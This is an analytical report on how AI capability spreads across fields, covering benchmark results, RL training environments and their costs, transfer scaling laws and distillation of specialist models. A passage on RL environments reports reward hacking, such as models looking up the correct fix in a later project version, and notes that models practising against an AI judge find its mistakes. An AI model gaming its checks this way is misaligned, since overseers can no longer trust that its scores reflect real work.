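The average success rate ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide. Hardly any field was left out, but this doesn't show the weak fields catching up. If the theorem prover followed this pattern, it would improve at law along with everything else, but law would remain one of its harder fields.

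The true spread is probably wider than 20 points. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, supplied all the necessary information in the prompt, and asked for answers of at most 700 words. Those choices would exclude many of the hardest parts of a job, such as finding out what a client really wants. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

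The standard of success was fairly low too. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Beating an average worker is still a lower standard than matching an expert.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because some models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare the benchmarks with one another and estimate how hard each one is and how capable each model is.

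A single number summarizes a model's performance across benchmarks surprisingly well. In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark correlations, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The index's median correlation with individual benchmarks was 0.90, though one correlation was as low as 0.46. The index's correlations are partly circular because it is calculated from the same benchmarks.

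Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models, to the same kind of data. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

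Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it brings gains in every field. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

A made-up example shows how high the correlations could be without any transfer. Suppose developers train their models separately in ten fields and spend more on every field each year. Suppose also that differences in overall spending contribute a variance of 3 to the models' scores in each field, and that each field adds independent variation with a variance of 1. Scores in any two fields would then have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, close to the figure Epoch AI found, even though training in one field did not improve performance in another.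 Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It considers developers' spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if such training also transferred well. The controlled training experiments on small models are a more direct test, but their results are mixed.

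Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found a single general factor, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Even a perfect correlation between scores in different fields would not show that a model is an expert in all of them, because comparisons between models do not reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower in law than in mathematics, the correlation between the two would be 1 and law would still be weak. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* faces this problem when it puts people and AI models on the same scale, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI. It therefore replaces the single scale with four.

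### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

The latest results still differ enormously from one kind of work to another.

| Test | Work involved | Best result | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics problems | 98% | a correct answer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up | solving the puzzles |
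| GDPval | well-specified professional tasks in 44 occupations | roughly 74% | work that raters consider as good as an expert's, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | complete freelance projects | 15.8% | work that a reasonable client would accept |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the FrontierMath score for the model of the same name, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. When these problems came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, although Epoch AI has since corrected many of the problems.

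Both of the ARC-AGI-3 scores are also Astra's. OpenAI reports 99.9%, using its own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% in a standard set-up that favours no developer, and it treats this score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score may be more relevant to users who have access to OpenAI's features. Software around the model made a difference of 37 points, so developers may be able to fix some apparent weaknesses fairly easily without retraining.

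OpenAI, which developed Astra, also calls it the world's best model for using a computer and says it can fill in online forms and update customer records. Even if Astra is the best, that doesn't show how far computer use still trails software work.

GDPval compares AI work with that of professionals who average 14 years of experience. In 2025 the leading model won or tied in 47% of comparisons, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. The more recent figure, which also includes ties, is roughly 74%. Newer models have improved further on a variant called GDPval-AA, where *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1861, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead in Elo, the rating system used in chess, means that raters should prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't measure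 how often Opus 5 would beat a human expert.

### Finished work and partial progress

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a much harsher test. It uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for money, including 3D models, floor plans, animated videos and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit for the rest.

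When the index launched in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% in July 2026. Some of this sixfold increase probably reflects a better set-up, because the original tests allowed at most $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

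Scale Labs also has judges compare pairs of AI submissions, which gives credit for partial progress. On that measure, newer models improved steadily while almost none of them could finish a project. Among the early failures, 45.6% involved amateurish quality and 35.7% incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. A firm that employs people to correct AI drafts would benefit from partial progress long before the automation rate rose, although a system that needs such corrections hasn't reached expert level.

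Automated grading can blur this distinction. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the average success rate of four earlier models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and computer use is among current agents' weakest skills.

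The gap between 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index has several likely causes. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs leave more for the worker to figure out. The freelance projects also require much more visual work. Neither test covers a whole job, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores on both to mean that AI could take over entire digital professions.

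Some weaknesses affect many fields at once. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. This hallucination rate was down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. A lawyer who guessed that often would be dangerous, even if the rest of their work was good. Models also seem to learn little from practice while in use. In a test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models played the same complex board game repeatedly, with little sign that experience helped them.

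### Has the gap narrowed?

The weak fields have improved, but mathematics has improved more. Fable 5 completed more than six times as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as the best agent did when the index launched, and models that once trailed experts on GDPval's tasks now match or beat them in most comparisons. The best score on the hardest FrontierMath problems started at about 5%, close to the best Remote Labor Index score of 2.5%, but is now about 82 points higher than the best score on that index.

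That comparison is crude, since a percentage point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability, including time horizons, Elo ratings and Epoch AI's index, has steps of equal size. If so, whether a gap between two fields has grown or shrunk can depend on the choice of scale.

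The maximum score on each test also makes the gap hard to interpret. FrontierMath scores can rise by only two more points, so the gap will almost certainly shrink if models keep improving at freelance work. If next year's best scores were 100% and 50%, the gap would fall from 82 points to 50, even if the models had improved at mathematics far beyond what FrontierMath can measure. The improvement in freelance work would still matter for widening, but the smaller gap wouldn't show that weak fields grow faster than strong ones.

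The available benchmarks also probably make AI look more capable than it is. Researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and METR notes that developers can easily train on such tasks with reinforcement learning. People may also tend to build benchmarks for abilities they expect to improve soon. METR's nine benchmarks mostly left out skills that management and nursing depend on, though it names these as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

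## How quickly can a system be trained for a further field?

A developer that wants its mathematics model to do legal work can train it directly on legal tasks instead of waiting for its legal skills to improve along with everything else. Adding a field costs little compared with what the leading developers already spend if a computer can score the work. Extra money helps much less when results take years to arrive or nobody can reliably say which of two answers is better.

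### From tasks to a training run

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, describe what a developer has to assemble for reinforcement learning. For office work, the developer might need a copy of Excel, an instruction to make a table of revenue by region, and a program that compares the result with a correct table. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of such tasks. In programming, each task often gets its own environment, because it is easy to set up a software project in a particular state.

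The easiest tasks to collect are those that people have already done and recorded. To train its model DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese developer DeepSeek searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reported problems paired with the changes that fixed them (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). An AI agent then installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a case only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. It trained the model on 24,667 of these tasks.

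Developers can also invent tasks. DeepSeek had an agent create 4,417 tasks across 1,827 artificial environments. One task is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget on the second day that depends on the price of the hotel. The agent wrote a solution and a checking program for each task, then made the task harder step by step. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best closed competitor solved 62%. The method works because a valid itinerary is hard to find but easy to check. Much legal work lacks this property, since finding the flaw in a contract can take as much skill as drafting it.

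The scoring rule often causes the most trouble. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In some coding environments, for example, a model could look up the correct fix in a later version of the project that the builders had left accessible. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was their most important quality standard, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

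Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. DeepSeek's training algorithm has the model attempt each task many times, then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If one attempt in 64 succeeds and earns 1 point, it gets about +0.98 and each failure gets about −0.02, so the model shifts towards the successful approach. If all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that falls to 6%.

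A closed theorem prover would fail every legal task and so learn nothing, while a general model could start with simple tasks and move on to harder ones.

After training, the developer has to test the model again in its other fields, because the experiments on small models found that mathematics training could badly damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Such damage is common enough that developers have methods for repairing it. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) names two models, GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose developers used distillation to combine or restore abilities that had declined between stages of training.

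### What one more field costs

| Item | Reported or estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| One task with its scoring rule | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs |

The first and third figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. It reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies, which developers can reuse for later models. A developer that wants exclusive use of an environment pays roughly four to five times as much.

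Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost. They assumed that each attempt would soon run to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that a token would cost what xAI charged for its model Grok 4 ($15 per million), and that a model would make 64 attempts at each task:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

They then assumed that the developer would use each task in five training runs. The same calculation gives $96 per run at the length they were seeing in August 2025, about 100,000 tokens. The estimate may also be too high because it uses a retail price, which is probably above what xAI pays to run the model. Erdil and colleagues sell environments, and they were arguing that customers should pay more for each task. Their reasoning is still sensible, because a developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a task has little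 reason to save money by buying a bad one.

We can use these prices to estimate the cost of a whole field. Suppose law needs 10,000 tasks, more than twice the number of DeepSeek's artificial tasks but less than half the number of its coding tasks. The tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, and computing would cost $24 million. Twenty copies of complex products would add $6 million, for a total of $32 million to $50 million. Forty such fields would cost about $1.3 billion to $2 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. The number of tasks is a guess, and reaching expert level might take ten times as many. But a leading developer could probably afford the cost for a field that suits this kind of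 training.

Good training tasks are harder to get than money. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that it is fairly easy to find experts but harder to manage them and check their work. For instance, contractors may secretly use a language model to write the tasks. One researcher complained of copies of websites that were too buggy to be useful. A developer that tried to train a system for ten new fields at once would need a separate group of people able to recognise good work in each one.

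Computing power could also become a tighter limit. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on the later stages of training as on pretraining, and it expected further gains from spending more. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, argues that AI has improved unusually fast since 2024 because developers were increasing RL from a very small share of their computing. Once RL takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Genewein and colleagues observe that the later stages have started to overtake pretraining, which suggests that the easy increases may already be over. In response to a similar argument, Epoch AI says that there is little data on how RL scales and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

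### How much data earlier training saves

A model that has already read widely needs less material in a new field than one that starts from nothing. The best-known attempt to measure the saving is by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models saw only Python, while others had first learned from ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

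D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python the pretrained model was fine-tuned on, and N is its number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python. A million to the power 0.18 is about 12, and a billion to the power 0.38 is about 2,630, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters.

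Pretraining on ordinary text was therefore worth about 600 times as much Python as the developer supplied. With ten million characters of Python, the pretraining is worth about 910 million characters, which is more in total but only 91 times the amount supplied. Relative to the data supplied, pretraining saves the most when the new field has little data, which is encouraging for fields with few good examples.

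Pretraining on related data saves even more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. For the same model and the same million characters, D_T is then about 2.1 billion characters, 3.5 times as much as with text alone. Hernandez and colleagues were surprised that the benefit of other code wasn't larger.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining sometimes did harm. When there was plenty of Python data to train on, small pretrained models never caught up with models trained only on Python. The researchers called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to have left the parameters in a state that adapted badly. They suggested that large models might behave differently.

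Later research has put a limit on the savings. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes a model's prediction error with a formula that can be written as

error = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E.

In this formula, p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of data from the new field, E is the part of the text that nobody could predict, and A, a and b are constants. As p grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, but G, the transfer gap, remains. If the first term is 0.1 and G is 0.4, unlimited pretraining would remove only a fifth of the avoidable error, and removing the rest would take data from the field itself. If G is small for law, a model with enough pretraining needs little more training in law, but if G is large, the developer has to supply a lot of legal practice.

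Which factors matter most depends on the kind of data. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on performance in a new task, followed by model size, and that the amount of data from the task itself had comparatively little effect.

None of these formulas predicts how long it would take to train an AI mathematician to practise law. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python and didn't study reinforcement learning. They also measured success by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a model could predict a lawyer's sentences very well and still choose losing arguments.

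### Combining specialists in one model

A developer could train one model on every field at once, or on one field after another. Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each field and then distil the specialists into a single model. This lets teams work in parallel, and a failed training run in law doesn't force the team working on mathematics to start again.

For V3.2, DeepSeek started from one pretrained model and trained specialists in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, coding agents, search agents and general agents. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's area. DeepSeek says that a further stage of mixed RL effectively closed the gap, but it gives no figures for this comparison.

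Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, developed a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The combined model, or student, writes its own answer to a question. The specialist model for that field then computes the probability it would have assigned to each word. The training signal for a word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the specialist 0.6, the signal is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the student becomes more likely to use that word. If the specialist gave it only 0.05, the signal is about −1.4. Because the student trains on its own answers, its own mistakes are corrected and it can learn to recover from a bad start, which it would not learn from a specialist's good answers alone.

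*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others on a 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model kept. At 0%, the combined model is no better than the starting model, and at 100% it is as good as the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Fixing software | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
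| Xiaomi's distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| RL on all three fields together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Imitating the specialists' written answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one field after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Training on one field after another gave its worst results in mathematics. The model was trained on mathematics second, and its performance there fell while it was learning to fix software. A developer that added fields one at a time would have to watch for this kind of decline.

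Xiaomi's lead over the next-best method is small. In software, it is 8 of 500 test problems. The lead may also depend on how carefully researchers set up the alternatives. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study of text models in which well-tuned imitation of written answers did as well as Xiaomi's method, and combining parameters recovered most of the gains. It seems safer to conclude that several methods can combine specialists with modest losses than that Xiaomi's is the best.

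The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, but not equally well on every task. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after distillation. On a hard mathematics contest, the model rose from 76.9% to 84.4%, above its specialist teacher's 82.6%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, less than a third of the way to its teacher's 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi had no writing specialist in this comparison, and the best available teacher was an earlier version of the model itself.

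Other developers have adopted similar methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. DeepSeek combined them by having the final model learn from its own answers, as Xiaomi does. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as further models that use such methods. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists. Only one specialist gives feedback on each answer, so the computing needed for feedback doesn't rise with the number of specialists.

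A specialist may be unable to teach this way if its training history differs from the student's. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger model that was better at mathematics but had a different training history. The student became worse at mathematics than it had been before it had any teacher, and in another version of the experiment its scores fell below 1%. The larger model assigned such low probabilities to so many of the student's words that its feedback was mostly negative. A developer can sometimes avoid this by first training the student briefly on the teacher's written answers. But a company with a superhuman theorem prover couldn't simply combine it with somebody else's legal model and expect to keep both skills.

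A specialist can also improve after the models have been combined. Ma and colleagues used the combined model as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction-following, then distilled those too. The combined model's average share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%, and its performance at fixing software barely changed. So a developer can update some fields without retraining all of them, at least when there are only three fields.

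### Do more environments produce ability on unseen tasks?

If every new field needs its own tasks, scoring rules and specialist, a model can expand into new fields only as fast as people provide them. It would expand much faster if training in the first twenty fields made the twenty-first easy to learn. People disagree about whether this will happen.

Mechanize, the start-up that Erdil and colleagues founded, expects that a model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) in enough kinds of environment will learn general skills, such as recovering from an error or finding its way around unfamiliar software, and apply them to tasks that nobody trained it for. It bases this on an analogy with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Earlier language models usually needed extra training for each task, but GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could attempt many new tasks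 after seeing a few examples. Mechanize thinks RL is still at the earlier stage because developers have used too few kinds of environment.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees developers' spending on training environments as evidence against this. People don't need to practice with every program they might use at work. If models learned as people do, developers wouldn't have to pay for training on spreadsheets, then web browsers, then customer databases. Patel also points out that most jobs depend on details of a particular company that no developer could build into a model beforehand.

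Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in a 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, which would explain why they do so well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

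The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company trains a person for one job, but a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies. Spreadsheet practice at $2,000 a task would be worth buying even if the model could have worked out most spreadsheets by itself, because the practice makes every copy a little more reliable. People who generalise well also take courses, so the purchases show that training on a skill still helps, but not how badly the model would do without it.

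DeepSeek's tests of V3.2 provide some direct evidence of generalisation. They used three collections of tool-use tasks whose environments and tools had not been part of the model's RL training. V3.2 scored 45.9%, 38.0% and 35.2%, while Kimi K2, an open competitor, scored 35.6%, 20.4% and 17.6%. This is consistent with Mechanize's view, but the two models differ in many ways besides the environments they were trained in. The tests also used new tools for a familiar kind of work, so they show that a model can transfer its skills from one piece of software to another, which is much easier than transferring them to a field such as surgery.

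The theorem prover's practice may be a poor starting point for learning another field. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than other tasks do. But Xiaomi reports that practice with coding agents also raised its model's scores in mathematics and general reasoning.

Sutskever's comparison is harder to answer. What people gain from evolution and childhood may explain why they seem to learn to see and walk quickly, but it doesn't explain how quickly they learn programming. A better reply is that an AI's speed can make up for its inefficient learning, since a developer can run 10,000 hours of practice in parallel in an afternoon. This works only where the practice is digital and a computer can score it, so Sutskever's point matters most in other fields.

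The dispute would be easier to settle if developers published the number of tasks each new field required, but none has. Suppose a model needs 10,000 tasks to reach expert level in its first field outside mathematics. If it needs 1,000 in the twentieth, Mechanize is right, and the remaining fields should follow quickly. If it still needs 10,000, Patel is right, and each field will require about as many tasks as the one before it.

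### Fields that resist the recipe

In some kinds of work, there is no reliable way to score quality. This is a problem even in programming. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a program's tests but some are much better designed, and the tests don't show which. The problem is bigger in law, where the quality of the argument is most of the job.

Developers have responded with rubrics. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge scores each attempt against the list. DeepSeek and Xiaomi use rubrics for tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric for a legal brief can reward citing the right precedents and dealing with the strongest objection, and $2,000 would pay for several hours of a lawyer's time to write the rubric. But an AI judge can pass bad work. The Center for AI Safety's judge passed far more freelance work than human judges did.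 A model that practises against such a judge a million times will probably find the judge's mistakes.

Developers can also train a model on examples of good work instead of scoring its output. Barber and Denain report that this is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't. Imitation is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies, but a model only needs to reach expert level to count as capable in a further field. Imitation might be enough for a large part of law.

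Slow feedback is a different problem, because more spending doesn't solve it. RL proceeds in rounds, and each round has to wait for the scores from the one before. The small Qwen model that Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained on mathematics went through 200 rounds, and DeepSeek ran thousands for V3.2. If every round had to wait a week for cells to grow, 200 rounds would take nearly four years. A thousand laboratories could run more experiments in each round, but each round would still take a week. If the scores came from lawsuits that last two years, a developer could complete only one round in three years.

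Simulation is often proposed as a way to reduce the number of experiments needed. If a program can predict experimental results well enough, a model can practise on the program, with only occasional checks in the laboratory. Existing data can also replace some new experiments, as when AlphaFold was trained on decades of measurements from the Protein Data Bank. Both methods depend on what people already know. RL is good at exploiting errors in a scoring program, and a simulator of a living cell would have many errors.

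Some knowledge isn't written down anywhere. Biologists learn from practice how a healthy cell culture looks and how hard to shake a tube, and published protocols leave out much of this. A randomised trial published in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much written advice helps with such work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory procedures, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but with so few completions it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

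The trial tested how much models from mid-2025 could help people, and models have improved a great deal since then. It also didn't measure what an AI could do with its own cameras and robotic equipment, or how well it could plan experiments for a skilled technician. A model might be excellent at biology in those conditions and still be unable to teach a beginner basic laboratory techniques. But almost all the participants failed despite having help from models trained on far more biology than any person has read, so broad knowledge from text doesn't seem to be enough for laboratory work.

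The most ambitious reply is that models will acquire this kind of knowledge on the job. A model that kept learning in use could start as a mediocre assistant in a thousand laboratories and combine what all its copies learned. If that worked, Patel's objection about the details of particular companies would be much weaker. Current models show little sign of learning this way. For example, they don't improve when they play a board game repeatedly.

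Developers can get some of the benefit sooner by recording real work and turning it into tasks. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories. Barber and Denain think such partnerships probably involve building environments or tasks. But developers can't count on getting access. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

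### Forty fields in a year

Suppose a developer wants to bring its mathematics model to expert level in forty more fields. Each field takes one team three months, and the developer has ten teams. They can finish ten fields every three months, so all forty take a year.

Now suppose that four of the forty fields, perhaps including parts of medicine and law, need three years of real-world feedback. The teams start the experiments or begin following the cases in these four first, then work on the other fields while the results come in. After one year, the model is an expert in 36 fields, or 90%. It reaches 100% at the end of the third year.

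With ten more teams, the developer could finish the 36 faster fields in about six months, but the four slow ones would still take three years. If it started the slow fields only at the beginning of month 10, they would take until the end of month 45. If each slow field needed one of the original ten teams full-time throughout, only six teams would be left for the other 36 fields, which would take 18 months.

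In this example, the developer widens the model's abilities within a year, though the model is still not an expert in four of the fields. People who call this fast and people who point to those four fields could both be describing the model correctly.

The three-month figure is an assumption, and so is the claim that only four fields have slow feedback. Slow feedback may instead affect a small part of nearly every field. A lawyer has to judge which cases will settle, an engineer which designs will last, and a manager which employees will do well, and each waits years to learn whether they were right. If a tenth of the work in every field takes three years of feedback to learn, and an expert must be able to do that tenth, then after one year the model can do 90% of the work in all forty fields but isn't yet an expert in any of them.

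## Can a team of copied specialists do a generalist's work?

A developer may need months to train a model for a new field, but it can copy a trained model about as easily as any other large file. Ten thousand identical copies of the theorem prover could attempt far more problems each week, but none would have the legal skills that the original lacks.

Producing more work still helps within a field. Kilov cites research on creative work that supports an "equal-odds rule", under which each new product has roughly the same chance of being a hit, so people who produce more tend to have more hits. By that rule, ten thousand copies of a mathematics specialist would make many more discoveries than one, though only in mathematics, if they avoided repeating one another's work.

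A generalist's work often crosses fields. Suppose a company wants to patent a new way of growing cells. Someone has to understand the biology, search for earlier inventions and draft claims that will hold up in court. A team of copies can do this job only if the copies differ from one another.

The simplest way to make the copies differ is to give them different instructions. The owner can tell one copy to act as a patent lawyer and another to attack its arguments, which may bring out legal ability that the model already has from pretraining. Tools can supply facts, such as court decisions from a database, and do calculations. Copies can also keep and reread notes, so one can have a client's history and another the details of a laboratory's equipment. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so a copy that can't tell a strong legal argument from a weak one will probably still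 struggle even with a library of precedents.

Further training is the most reliable way to add a missing skill, but it requires the same training environments as broadening a single model would. The developer avoids only the step of merging the specialists into one model, and has to get them to work together instead.

### The cost of another copy

Human expertise is scarce because each new expert takes years to train, but another copy of an AI needs only the computing power to run it. Genewein and colleagues point out that an owner can copy an AI's memory as well as its code. If one copy has spent a week reading the files in a patent dispute, the owner can make a hundred copies of it that have all read them. Identical copies can also pool the adjustments that training makes to their parameters, so each can benefit from what the others learn.

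Running a large team can still be expensive. If one copy costs $10 an hour (an invented figure), ten thousand copies running all year would cost $876 million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same team would cost about $55 million a year after two years and less than $1 million after five. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate. But a state-of-the-art team might not get cheaper, because newer models may need much more computing power.

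### The case for a broad team

The researcher K. Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence could take the form of many coordinated services, each with a limited task, instead of one system that does everything. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. A customer with a patent problem would use a biology service, a legal search service and a drafting service. AI would also help develop new services as people needed them.

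*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) adds an economic argument. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it reads. Developers usually increase both together, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a hundredth of the computing to train. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 smaller models would have ten times as many parameters in total, and each would be cheaper to run.

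This calculation leaves out training data. Each of the 100 models is trained on a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they use ten times as much. If they are all trained on the same general text, they will store much of the same knowledge a hundred times over. If each is trained only on text about its own field, the developer has to find far more specialised text. Another problem, which Drexler acknowledges, is that the people who can choose good data and judge the results mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not at AI companies. He expects AI assistants to help these experts build their own models.

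Drexler thinks large general models will remain, with generality becoming a specialty of its own. A large model would work out what a task requires, keep track of the context and call on specialists. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni's range is wide, but almost entirely within biomedicine.

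*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, human-level general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents pass each task to whichever of them has the best skills or tools for it. If no agent can do the whole task, they break it into parts.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis even though none of its members can.

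The example doesn't show much breadth, since a single general model with a search engine and a place to run code could attempt all four jobs. A team of specialists would be more impressive if its members had skills that no single model combined, such as expert patent law and expert cell biology.

Under this hypothesis, capability could broaden suddenly if good specialists already existed in most fields and a better orchestrator connected them. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, as well as for a gradual accumulation of skills. They expect high costs of deploying agents to delay the process, and common standards for communication between agents to speed it up. But somebody has to build the specialists first, and a superhuman AI mathematician would do little to help produce specialists in fields such as law or biology.

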